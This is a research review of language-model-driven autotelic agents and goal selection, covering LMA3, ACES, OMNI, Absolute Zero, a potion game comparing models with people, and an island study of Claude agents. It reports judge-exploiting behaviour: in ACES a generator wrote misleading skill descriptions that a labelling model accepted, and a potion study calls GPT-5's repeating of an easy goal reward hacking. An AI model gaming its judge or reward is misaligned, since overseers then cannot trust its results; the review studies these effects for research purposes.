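This simple way of learning works because the kitchen is identical at the start of every episode. If someone moved the knife to another drawer, the stored sequences that use it would fail. Colas and colleagues chose this method to limit the number of calls to ChatGPT, which still came to 550,000 and cost about $4,400. The study therefore tests how well a language model generates goals, but provides little evidence about whether an agent could learn robust skills from them.

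LMA3 discovered about 9,000 distinct goals in 10,000 episodes. This figure counts each wording separately, so "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" would be two goals. Still, some goals, such as "waste food" and "refrigerate the yellow apple", went beyond the game's own vocabulary.

To find out whether the agents also learned things that people would want, the researchers wrote a list of 69 goals, which they did not show to the agents. The goals included slicing an apple, opening the fridge and preparing the recipe in the game's cookbook. Most versions of LMA3 learned to reach a large fraction of them. The researchers then searched each agent's stored sequences with a program that recognised all 69 goals exactly. Success rose to 98 per cent without further practice, compared with 100 per cent for an agent that had trained on the list. LMA3 had already done nearly everything on the list,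 but the describer had sometimes mentioned other things instead.

### What eleven examples in a prompt can do

The describer's prompt includes 11 sample descriptions. In one version these were plain, such as "roast a white onion". In another, all 11 were more abstract, such as "open three containers" and "slice and cook an orange ingredient".

The abstract examples made the goals more diverse, and the effect lasted. More of the goals combined several actions, and slightly more used categories such as "fruit" instead of a particular object. Adding the proposer increased diversity only slightly. The abstract examples made no real difference on the 69 test goals (98 per cent against 99), which is unsurprising because nearly all of those goals involve a single action.

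The 11 short phrases that a person chose affected the range of goals more than the component designed to generate goals did. This weakens the paper's claim that LMA3 needs no human input.

### When the judge is wrong

To test the judge, the researchers had people label 100 episodes, of which 56 were successes and 44 were failures. ChatGPT was wrong about 9 per cent of the successes and 9 per cent of the failures. In this sample, about 93 per cent of the attempts it accepted were real successes. That share would be much lower for a goal that the agent rarely reaches, because there are more failures to mistake for successes. If the error rates stay the same, the figures are:

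| Attempts that really succeed | Accepted attempts that are real successes |
|---|---|
| 56% | 93% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 1% | 9% |

The judge's rewards are therefore least reliable for new, hard goals, the ones an autotelic agent most needs to learn. LMA3's memory keeps the shortest sequence for each goal, so a short sequence that the judge wrongly accepted can replace a longer one that works. The researchers also used this judge to measure how well agents had mastered the goals they discovered, so those scores contain the same errors. The test on 69 goals avoids this weakness because it used hand-written checks.

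### Goals written as code

One remedy is to have the language model write a program that checks for success. In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024) had a model write each goal as code for a reward function, guided by estimates of how difficult and learnable the goal would be. A single agent trained on all the goals, choosing which to practise based on its own learning progress. In preliminary experiments, a larger share of the goals was learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC (described below).

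A program takes little compute to run, but it can only check what the simulator reports, and it may be a poor translation of the goal. If the goal is to tidy the kitchen and the program only checks that the knife is in its drawer, it will count the goal as met even when there are potatoes all over the floor.

Programming puzzles avoid much of this difficulty because each puzzle is a program that checks answers. For example, a puzzle might return "true" only for a correct list of the digits of 8⁸⁸ split into strings of eight. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that produces such puzzles. Each of its goals is a combination of programming skills, such as recursion and geometry, from a list of 20.

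ACES picks a combination of skills at random, shows a language model three existing puzzles that use similar skills, and asks for new, harder ones. A second model then tries each new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards puzzles that this model never solves and scores the rest by how often it fails, so a puzzle solved once in 50 attempts gets 98 out of 100. Across the 11 models tested, the resulting puzzles were on average three times as hard as those in existing benchmarks.

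Python could check the answers, but ACES relied on a language model to label the skills that each puzzle required. In early experiments, the generator sometimes wrote a simple puzzle and a description listing all the requested skills, whether or not the puzzle needed them. The labelling model accepted these descriptions, so the mislabelled puzzles seemed to fill rare combinations of skills. ACES therefore used them more often as examples, which spread the misleading descriptions even though nobody had trained the generator to write them.

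Julien Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by writing the descriptions in a separate step that did not mention the requested skills. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems. They conclude that when one model generates solutions and another judges them, the judge becomes part of what the system optimises against.

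### Filtering goals for interest

A goal can be learnable and easy to check but still pointless. An agent could rearrange cutlery in new patterns forever and make progress on each one. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines learning progress with a language model's prediction of what people would find interesting. The model receives a list of the tasks the agent already does well and sorts the others into interesting and boring. The program then multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

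An agent might be making equal progress on ten tasks, where nine are to get different amounts of wood and one is to get a pickaxe. If it chose by learning progress alone, it would choose the pickaxe task 10 per cent of the time. If the language model labels the nine wood tasks boring, the agent chooses the pickaxe task about 99 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested this in the game Crafter. They defined 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, which repeated an interesting task a set number of times. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table shows the median number of tasks, over ten runs, that the agent learned to complete at least 20 per cent of the time.

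| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting or boring tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress, filtered for interest | 82 | 14 |

The filter also helped the agent learn more of the boring tasks, probably because making advanced tools requires collecting the same materials many times. However, the researchers had decided in advance that repeats were boring, and they prompted the model for "interestingly different" skills and gave it examples. A filter that applied their definition exactly did about as well as the language model. Other tests, which used synonyms and combinations of tasks as the boring ones, had similar results. The experiments therefore show that the model can recognise redundant tasks, which is only a small part of knowing what people find interesting.

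In a second version, GPT-4 invented tasks for a simulated kitchen and wrote code to check them. The agent learned 13 of these tasks. With randomly generated tasks, it learned two when it used learning progress to choose among them and none when it chose uniformly at random. But the random tasks could require up to ten steps in a fixed order, such as breaking an egg and then putting a potato in the sink. Much of the advantage may come from GPT-4 proposing easier tasks.

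*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had language models write the simulated world as well as the task. After a robot had learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, for example, the system built a bridge with both. A model compares each new task with similar earlier ones and discards it if it is not interesting. If the robot fails to learn a task, the system rewrites it, for instance with fewer obstacles. In one short run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six.

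The success checks were less dependable, agreeing with people's judgements 72.7 per cent of the time in a study with 50 participants. A judge written as code can therefore still be inaccurate. The figure is not directly comparable with LMA3's, because judging a robot's movements is a different problem from reading a text record. The researchers had first tried models that judge success from images, but found them too inaccurate.

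OMNI-EPIC also trains a separate network for each task, so no single agent builds up a repertoire or chooses from it. We can call the whole system autotelic, but not the individual robots.

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interest to show flaws once a system optimises against it, as the labels in ACES did. They suggest updating the model regularly with people's feedback.

### Models that set problems for themselves

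In the self-play systems of 2025 and 2026, a language model invents problems and learns by solving them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to set and solve the problems. As the setter, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Training started with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

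The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The setter's reward depends on $p$, the fraction of attempts on which the solver succeeds:

$$r_{\text{set}} = 1-p \text{ if } 0<p<1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The setter's reward is 0.9 for a problem that the solver gets right once in ten attempts and 0.1 for one that it gets right nine times. It is zero for problems that the solver always or never solves. This reward measures difficulty, although the paper describes it as a reward for learnability. It also differs from the preference for goals with even odds of success, because it is highest for problems that the solver can barely solve. A program that generated a random number could earn a high reward without teaching the solver anything, so the system runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.

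The researchers tested the method on a small coding model with seven billion parameters. Its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had set itself only coding problems. This training used no problems written by people, but the base model had already trained on a great deal of human text and code. The gains could reflect new reasoning ability or better use of ability that the base model already had. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) addresses this question first.

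Later systems vary the design. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes an optimisation problem in words, along with its mathematical form and code, then tries to reconstruct the mathematics and code from the words alone. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the usual reward for difficulty with one based on how practising a problem changes the solver, which is closer to the idea behind learning progress.

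These systems meet the survey's minimal definition of an autotelic agent. Each problem comes with a way to check the answer, so it counts as a goal, and the system selects its own problems. But it selects them within narrow limits. In Absolute Zero, the designers fixed the three types of problem, the setter's reward and the use of Python to check answers. The model can keep writing new programs, but it cannot adopt a goal of another type. *Is this machine playing?* similarly argues that in autotelic and self-play systems generally, an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress.

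The goals in *CuES* (2025) are even less the agent's own choice. The agent invents tasks in an environment without rewards, but the researchers require these tasks to resemble the ones they will later test it on.

| System | Source of goals | Check for success | How the next goal is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMA3 | Language model | Language model | At random, later by the language model |
| Goals as code (2024) | Language model | Code from the language model | By learning progress |
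| OMNI, first version | Researchers' list | The game | By learning progress and a language model's filter |
| OMNI-EPIC | Language model | Code from the language model | By language models |
| Absolute Zero | The model in training | Python | By the same model, with a reward for difficulty |

### Are the agent's interests borrowed?

The central objection to using a language model to supply goals is that the agent takes on the biases and gaps of the model's training text. LMA3 gives some reason for concern. Its proposer's complex goals were all recipes of some kind, with variations such as a vegetarian or colourful meal. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrow kitchen environment. But in the same kitchen, the describer produced goals such as packing potatoes and apples in the dishwasher. The describer worked from what the agent had already done, sometimes at random, while the proposer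 had to generate a plausible next activity. The model's association of kitchens with cooking may therefore explain part of the pattern, though no experiment separates it from the effect of the environment.

A model may also repeat ideas from its training. Faldor and colleagues searched online for the worlds that OMNI-EPIC had created and found no matches, but they could not rule out that similar ones were in the training data. Julien Pourcel and colleagues argue that when a model is simply prompted for problems, their novelty and quality reflect its training data. ACES is meant to move beyond this by using puzzles it has already generated as examples.

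Other goals may be missing because people seldom put them into words. Colas and colleagues cite fine movements of a robot's hand as an example, and suggest combining LMA3 with methods that do not need language, such as DIAYN or Skew-Fit. The prompt also constrains the goals that an agent sets, and *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* points out that this happens even with an instruction as vague as maximising "long-term creative impact".

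In reply, Colas and colleagues argue that people inherit most of their goals too. We clap to encourage others, try to finish college and learn the piano because we live among people who do these things. An agent that learned in isolation would be unlikely to arrive at goals people care about. They therefore treat the language model as a crude substitute for the culture a child grows up in.

This is a good answer to the claim that an inherited goal cannot be the agent's own, since the same claim would rule out most human goals. But people also revise what they inherit. Someone who takes up the piano because of a parent may find that they dislike performing and start composing instead. LMA3's language model, however, never changes, and the agent's experience reaches it only through the prompt. If a type of goal taught the agent nothing, the model would have no record of that and could keep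 proposing it. All agents built on the same model also share its gaps, whereas people learn from many others who disagree. And a model's preferences may not match human ones well. Researchers have tested this by comparing the goals that models and people choose.

Colas and colleagues want agents to modify the goals they inherit and eventually influence the goals of others. LMA3 takes a first step by combining goals it has reached into larger ones. Colas and colleagues suggest that future versions track their own success rate or learning progress and use it to guide the describer, so that experience would affect which goals it describes to the agent. MAGELLAN's predictions of competence could supply such a signal. In Absolute Zero, experience already changes the model that sets the problems, but that model learns only to set valid problems that are hard to solve.

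## Do language-model agents choose goals as people do?

OMNI and similar systems use a language model to pick out goals that people would find interesting. This assumes that the model's judgments about what is worth doing resemble a person's. To test this, researchers need to find out how people choose goals when nobody tells them what to learn, and then give models the same choice.

### How people choose what to practise

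*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out the answer. Players made 15 compulsory guesses on each family, then chose which family to see on each of 250 further turns. Everyone earned one dollar, whatever their score.

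The families differed in difficulty, and one was impossible to learn because the program chose its members' favourite food at random. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 received no goal except to finish the turns. The table shows how the two groups divided their free turns.

| What decided the monster's food | No learning goal | Told to learn |
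|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33% | 21% |
| One feature, with a second that was irrelevant | 21% | 19% |
| Two features combined | 22% | 23% |
| Chance | 23% | 37% |

Many people learned without being asked to. Of the 186 players given no learning goal, 120 mastered at least two families, and 52 mastered all three that were learnable. Of the 196 players told to learn, 146 mastered at least two and 88 mastered all three. The instruction to learn helped overall, but it also led people to spend more than a third of their turns on the family that nobody could learn.

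Ten and colleagues then looked for a formula that could predict each player's choices. They gave every family $i$ a value at each turn $t$:

$$U_{i,t} = w_{PC} \times PC_{i,t} + w_{LP} \times LP_{i,t}$$

$PC$ is the player's success over the last 15 guesses about that family, and $LP$ is learning progress, the change in success between the earlier and later parts of those 15 guesses. The weights $w$ differ from player to player. A player with a negative $w_{PC}$ seeks families that produce many errors, while one with a positive $w_{LP}$ seeks families where success is rising.

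The formula with both terms fitted better than either term alone for 71 per cent of the players who were told to learn and 74 per cent of the others, even after a penalty for the extra weight. Players who mainly sought errors drifted towards the random family, where about half of all guesses are wrong however long someone practises. Of these players, 35 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64 per cent of those who mainly followed learning progress. However, the researchers grouped players by the choices they had made, so the difference doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results.

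Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer with a sequence of events when they were making more progress at predicting it. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 four-year-olds guess where cartoon characters were hiding. The children preferred characters that were new to them or offered more learning progress.

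### The potion game

In the monster game, the player chooses an activity, but the aim is always to guess correctly. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) designed a game in which players choose the goal itself. The player is an apprentice alchemist who can try to brew any of six potions. Each potion needs two or four ingredients in a particular order. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion has 24. After each attempt, the player learns only whether it worked. Some potions are ingredients for others, so learning one recipe can help with another.

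Players first try each potion twice in random order. For the next 144 attempts, they choose the potion themselves. A surprise test follows, with four attempts at each of the six potions and at each of two new ones whose recipes players could work out from the others. Players receive nothing extra for learning the recipes.

Players of the game can make progress that their success rate doesn't show. Suppose a player has tried six of the 12 possible recipes for a potion, and all have failed. The success rate is still zero, so ordinary learning progress is zero too. But the chance that the next untried recipe works has risen from one in 12 to one in six. The 2024 paper calls this latent learning progress, and concludes that it helps drive people's choices. Latent learning progress would give an agent a reason to persist with a goal it has never reached, if the agent can keep track of what it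 has ruled out.

Many players made this easier by trying ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen (first and second, first and third, and so on), so they had to remember only their last attempt. Players also tended to rehearse the recipes in cycles once they had learned them.

### Five models play the same game

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the game into text and compared the choices of 175 people with those of five models. Four were general-purpose models. The fifth, Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate human behaviour. Each model played 50 times, with a record of all its earlier attempts in the prompt.

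The researchers measured the variety of goals by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of free attempts that went to potion $i$. A player who always picks the same potion scores 0, one who divides the attempts evenly between two scores 0.69, and one who picks all six equally often scores 1.79. Repetition is the share of attempts that went to the same potion as the previous attempt. A player who chose at random would repeat about 17 per cent of the time. The test score measures how many recipes the player knows, regardless of which potions they preferred to brew. The table gives averages.

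| Player | Entropy | Repetition | Success while choosing freely | Test score | Score on new potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% | 9% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% | 6% |

GPT-5 typically brewed one easy potion throughout the free phase and succeeded every time. On the test, it got roughly one recipe in six right. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model exploits a known way to get positive feedback. But the prompt described a game about creating potions and included no instruction to learn all the recipes, so repeating a success was reasonable. The people had no such instruction either, and most of them explored anyway. The result therefore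 shows a difference in inclination more than a lack of ability.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse because it usually repeated a potion it could not brew. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often. Its low success rate may depend on the wording. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure, its success rate rose from 7 to 45 per cent, although it still repeated its goal 96 per cent of the time.

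Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It repeated goals and chose easy potions about as often as they did, and it sometimes rehearsed potions in cycles. But the amount learned varied less between its runs than between people, and it rarely tried ingredients in screen order. People did this 13 times on average, and no model did it more than four times. The models could see every past attempt, so they may not have needed to do this, but hiding older attempts did not make them do it more. On all the measures combined, every model differed more from the person most similar to it than people differed from one another.

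### What reasoning, personas and a newer model changed

The researchers then asked three of the models to reason step by step before each choice. Reasoning helped the models achieve the goals they chose, but it did not reliably make those goals more varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repetition fell to 30 per cent, so it switched goals more often than people do. Qwen3 32B became more varied, and its test score doubled to 38 per cent. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, and its entropy fell to 0.04. Its success while choosing freely rose to 99 per cent, and its test score rose from 22 to 32 per cent.

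Telling the same three models to act like the university students in the original experiment also had little effect on GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through all six potions in a regular cycle about ten times per run, while people did so twice.

People saw the game on a screen while the models read text, which could have narrowed the models' choices. To test this, Molinaro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play a copy of the original game through a web browser. It repeated its previous goal 84 per cent of the time, had an entropy of 0.30, and scored 18 per cent on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated recipes that had failed. The text format alone therefore doesn't explain the narrow choices, although a model that has trouble reading a screen could also miss the feedback.

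In a second game, players fill fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time and lose their progress if they switch. People tend to stay with a kind too long after a better one becomes available. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B showed this tendency about as strongly as people, and GPT-5 showed it more strongly. Centaur switched too early, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only ten of its 40 runs, and only once in each. The data from this experiment were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training.

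These results weaken the case for using a language model as a stand-in for a person choosing what to learn. They are less direct evidence against OMNI, because a model could judge well what interests people and still choose a narrow range of goals for its own play. The runs with student personas come closest to testing that possibility, and they give it little support.

### Thirty hours on an island

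The potion game offers six goals and nothing else to do. *Is this machine playing?*, published in October 2026, describes agents in a much more open setting. The researchers had 13 copies of Claude Code, a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7, control a body on a simulated island with raised platforms, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents read descriptions of their surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects.

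Nobody assigned the agents a task. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the program put the objects back and cleared the agent's working context but kept its files, including a diary of events and a file for knowledge and techniques. Without these resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the variety over 30 hours depended partly on the resets.

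The agents built towers, climbed, made pictures with the cubes, invented sports and ran experiments. Eight of the 13 reached the Spire, the highest point on the island. One agent spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up blocks as bowling pins. Another never climbed a platform and spent most of its time making pictures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

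The paper identifies four signs of play that recur in theories of human and animal play:

- **Self-made rules.** One agent tried to circle a monument by hopping between eight cubes without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** An agent that began with a simple game of throw and catch later added greater heights, timing rules and more objects.
- **Make-believe.** After arranging 12 blocks as a clock, an agent stood in the position of the hour hand.
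- **Activity for its own sake.** An agent cancelled its record of 50 juggling catches when it found that the block had never really left its hands, and tried again under stricter rules.

A language model scored these signs in three Claude models over their first ten hours, without being told which model was which. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on each sign. The scores add up over episodes, so they reflect both how much of this behaviour there was and how clear it was. They can't show whether an agent enjoyed anything, and the paper leaves that question open. Bowling and basketball are common in the text that language models learn from, so training may explain much of the agents' choice of activities.

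### Did the agents learn anything?

To find out, the researchers gave the 13 experienced agents four new tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had never been on the island. Both groups used the same model weights and differed only in their memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
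| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

In the first task, twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but a hard impact makes the rock produce more cubes. Nearly all of the experienced agents had discovered this. When the researchers deleted every mention of this discovery from one agent's files, the agent built two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other three tasks stayed the same.

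Another agent had learned that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it while jumping. The designers did not know that their simulator allowed this, because a coding model had added the effect when it wrote the simulation. After the technique was deleted from its notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of one. But it put more objects on the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

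The notes also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers removed this claim from its notes. The agent that never climbed had written that jumping was useless for getting over obstacles, marked this as "verified", and advised itself not to waste time trying. The researchers chose three agents for these edits and ran each version five times per task, so the results show that notes can carry skills and errors, but not how often this happens.

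### How much did the curious character matter?

The main runs included a file that described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored, and fond of exploring and learning. That description could explain much of the behaviour, so the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

The curious character was therefore not necessary for varied behaviour, at least with Opus 4.7. But a moderate effect could easily go undetected in five runs, and these agents still received other encouragement. Their memory file came with instructions to record techniques, mark untested ideas as hypotheses, and note what would confirm or refute them. This gave the agents a reason to run experiments even without being told they were curious.

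The model and the coding assistant it ran in seem to have mattered more. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full description of the curious character but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a ground picture. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or organising their files. Each model ran in its own company's assistant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the assistant.

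### Is varied behaviour curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (November 2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore by chance, not out of curiosity. An agent can produce many different ideas by sampling repeatedly from the same model without improving its understanding of anything. They propose four conditions for calling an agent curious and suggest tests for them, then add a fifth condition for open-ended settings in which nobody supplies a question. The right-hand column applies these conditions to the island agents.

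| Condition | Suggested test | Evidence from the island |
|---|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens | One agent correctly predicted that a throw made while falling would go less far, but there was no systematic scoring |
| Its predictions improve through current experience | Check that its errors fall more than those of an agent without the experience | Experienced agents did better on three of four tasks, which is indirect evidence |
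| It chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them | Offer equally useful actions and see if it prefers the more informative one, then remove the signal behind that preference | No test |
| The improvement outlasts its context window | Clear the context with and without clearing the memory | Skills survived the hourly resets, and deleting notes removed them |
| It decides for itself what to investigate | None | Agents chose their own questions about the island |

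The third condition is the main gap. An agent that tests how high a block flies may be trying to reduce its uncertainty, or it may be producing what a curious character would do in a story, and its notes would be the same in either case. The human experiments come closer to meeting this condition because changes in learning progress helped predict what people chose next.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that keeping a memory can be part of curiosity but say it is not enough. An agent that looks up an old note acts on what it already believes, whereas a curious agent also looks for actions that would improve its beliefs. When the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, they recommend saying that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" rather than that the system lacks it. That is a fair conclusion about the island agents, but it is weaker than the paper's general claim that current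 agents explore by chance.

Critics could reply that a language model's predictions improve as it reads more about its situation, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this could satisfy the first two conditions, but maintain that it doesn't make the agent choose informative actions and that the improvement is lost when the context is removed. They also cite WorldLLM as meeting the first four conditions without any change to its weights, so by their own account fixed weights are not the real obstacle. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its environment and chooses actions by how badly those hypotheses predict the results.

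*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, April 2026) provides more direct evidence that agents can overlook what they find. The researchers hid complete solutions in the environments of agents working on assigned tasks, then counted how often an agent came across the solution and how often it opened or used it. The ranges cover three models.

| Type of task | Came across the solution | Opened or used it |
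|---|---|---|
| Jobs in a computer terminal | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Fixing software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps | Over 90% | Under 7% |

In the app tasks, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw this text in 97.5 per cent of its attempts and used the command in 0.5 per cent. The researchers had another model read the agents' reasoning, and it found that they typically went on without mentioning the solution, which suggests that they were not avoiding it because they suspected a trap or thought it was cheating. Agents used the solution much more readily when it appeared in the user's prompt.

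More reasoning helped in some settings. On the terminal tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11 per cent of attempts with little reasoning and 37 per cent with a lot. Instructions to investigate unfamiliar files helped too, but adding a file-editing tool made agents less likely to look at what they had found. Even with the best settings, the agents ignored most of the solutions they came across.

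### Why the studies disagree

The studies address different questions. Molinaro and colleagues compare models with people, but the island study has no human players, so it can't show whether its agents chose as people would. An agent can also show the four signs of play without meeting Amayuelas and colleagues' conditions for curiosity, because those conditions concern how it selects its actions.

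The settings differ as well. Engländer and colleagues gave their agents a job, and an agent trained to finish jobs may ignore anything that doesn't fit its plan. The island had no assigned job, so an unexpected discovery could become the next activity. The potion game had no assigned goal either, but it had a safe way to keep succeeding and little else to try.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was used in both the potion game and the island study. In the potion game, it kept choosing the first potion on the list. On the island, agents running on the same model showed all four signs of play, though less strongly than those running on Opus 4.7. The same model can therefore look rigid or playful depending on the setting, including the instructions and memory files.

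The model still matters. GPT-5.4 chose narrowly in the potion game, and GPT-5.5 did few kinds of things on the island, even with a prompt describing a curious character. Opus 4.7 behaved most variedly on the island but was not tested in the potion game. Testing it there, and testing people on the island, would separate the effects of the model and the setting much better than comparing the existing studies can.

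## What can a teacher change without choosing the agent's goals?

Nobody taught the agents in the potion game or on the island, but most children play near someone who can name things, make suggestions or put a toy within reach. Education researchers distinguish three situations. In direct instruction, a tutor sets the child's goals step by step. In free play, the child explores alone. In guided play, the child still explores, but a tutor intervenes to make the exploration more fruitful.

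In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud and colleagues look for the same situations in AI. Direct instruction corresponds to interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person trains an agent with feedback, commands or demonstrations. Free play corresponds to autotelic agents that learn alone. They find no counterpart to guided play, although education researchers believe it works best.

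### Between isolation and obedience

Sigaud and colleagues imagine a "truly autonomous" agent that decides everything alone, with no regard for people's needs or for ethics. They call it useless and perhaps dangerous. Such a robot might stack blocks all day without building anything its owner wanted, and the owner could not change what it did.

A wholly instructed agent has the opposite problem. It learns only when someone supplies a reward, and it stops changing once it has mastered the tasks it was given. To keep it learning, a tutor would have to monitor its progress and think up new tasks indefinitely, which is too much work for anyone.

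One solution is a weaker kind of autonomy. The agent sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them, but people can influence how it represents or samples goals. Children are autonomous in roughly this sense, since caregivers influence them without fully controlling them.

However, a teacher who influences how an agent samples goals can end up controlling which goals it pursues. Raising the probability of one goal to 100 per cent is equivalent to instructing the agent to pursue it. We therefore need a way to tell whether a teacher has given the agent more goals to choose from or has chosen for it.

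### A test for widening the repertoire

The test used here is our own and does not come from the literature. Teaching widens an agent's repertoire without fixing its objectives if it meets three conditions:

- **New goals:** the agent can represent more goals than before.
- **Same rule:** its selection rule has not changed.
- **Freedom to decline:** it may turn down a goal that the teacher offered, or drop it later.

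For example, suppose a robot arm has a red, a green and a blue block and can represent three goals: two blocks close together, two blocks apart, and one block on top of another. It picks 20 per cent of its goals at random and the rest by absolute learning progress. Its teacher wants it to discover pyramids, in which one block rests on two others.

If "pyramid" becomes a fourth goal, it starts with no record of progress and gets a quarter of the random choices, or 5 per cent of all choices. If the arm improves at pyramids, that share grows. If practice brings no improvement, the share stays at 5 per cent, which is how an agent with this rule declines a goal. Adding the goal also changes the probabilities of the other goals, but the rule is the same because it would still give the old probabilities if applied to the old goals and record.

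This test is stricter than what Sigaud and colleagues require, because they accept influence on sampling and want agents whose choices match their users' expectations. A robot with a job to do can fail the test without being defective.

### Five ways to teach the arm

| Means | What the teacher does | Part of the agent that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | Says "you built a pyramid" when a block happens to land on two others | Goal embeddings and achievement function |
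| Proposing a goal | Says "try to build a pyramid" | Repertoire, and the current goal if the agent obeys |
| Arranging the surroundings | Puts two blocks side by side, with the third in the gripper | Starting states, and so the experience in memory |
| Demonstrating | Builds a pyramid while the arm's camera is on | Policy, and the repertoire if the agent works out the goal |
| Rewarding | Gives the arm a point for every pyramid | Reward, and through it the policy or the selection rule |

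Describing passes the test most easily, because the agent gets a new phrase and an example of what it means but does not have to act on either. IMAGINE learned its goals this way. The teacher can still have a large influence. If the arm chose uniformly among its goals and the teacher described 27 different pyramids, 27 of its 30 goals would be pyramids, and it would spend 90 per cent of its time on them even though its rule for choosing goals had not changed. The 11 sample phrases in LMA3's prompt had a similarly large effect on what that agent pursued.

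A teacher can propose a goal without choosing it for the agent only if the agent adds the proposal to its repertoire and treats it like any other goal. GANGSTR, a block-building agent that learns with a tutor under a procedure called Help Me Explore, pursues a suggested goal immediately, so the tutor chooses the goal for that attempt. GANGSTR picks its own goals at other times.

Whether a teacher can widen an agent's goals by arranging its surroundings depends on where the agent gets those goals. DECSTR picks goals from block arrangements it has already encountered, so a teacher who starts an episode with stacked blocks can add to its repertoire without requesting a particular goal. If the agent could already represent pyramids as goals, the same help would make them easier to build but would add no new goal.

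Rewarding the arm usually interferes with its choice of goals. Suppose the arm gives itself 1 point for separating two blocks, and the teacher adds 2 points for any pyramid. The arm now earns more by building a pyramid, even when it has chosen to separate blocks. If the teacher instead rewards the choice of goal, this changes how the arm selects goals. A teacher can safely confirm or correct the arm's judgment that it has built a pyramid, because this changes only the achievement function. However, this feedback doesn't give the arm any new goals.

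### A learner that decides whom to ask

An agent can also keep control by deciding when to involve a teacher. In *Active choice of teachers, learning strategies and goals*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018) describe SGIM-ACTS, a learner from 2012 that does this. In their previous system, the robot imitated only when the teacher chose to demonstrate. They argue that if the robot can ask for help, it gets help when it needs it and the teacher no longer has to watch for mistakes.

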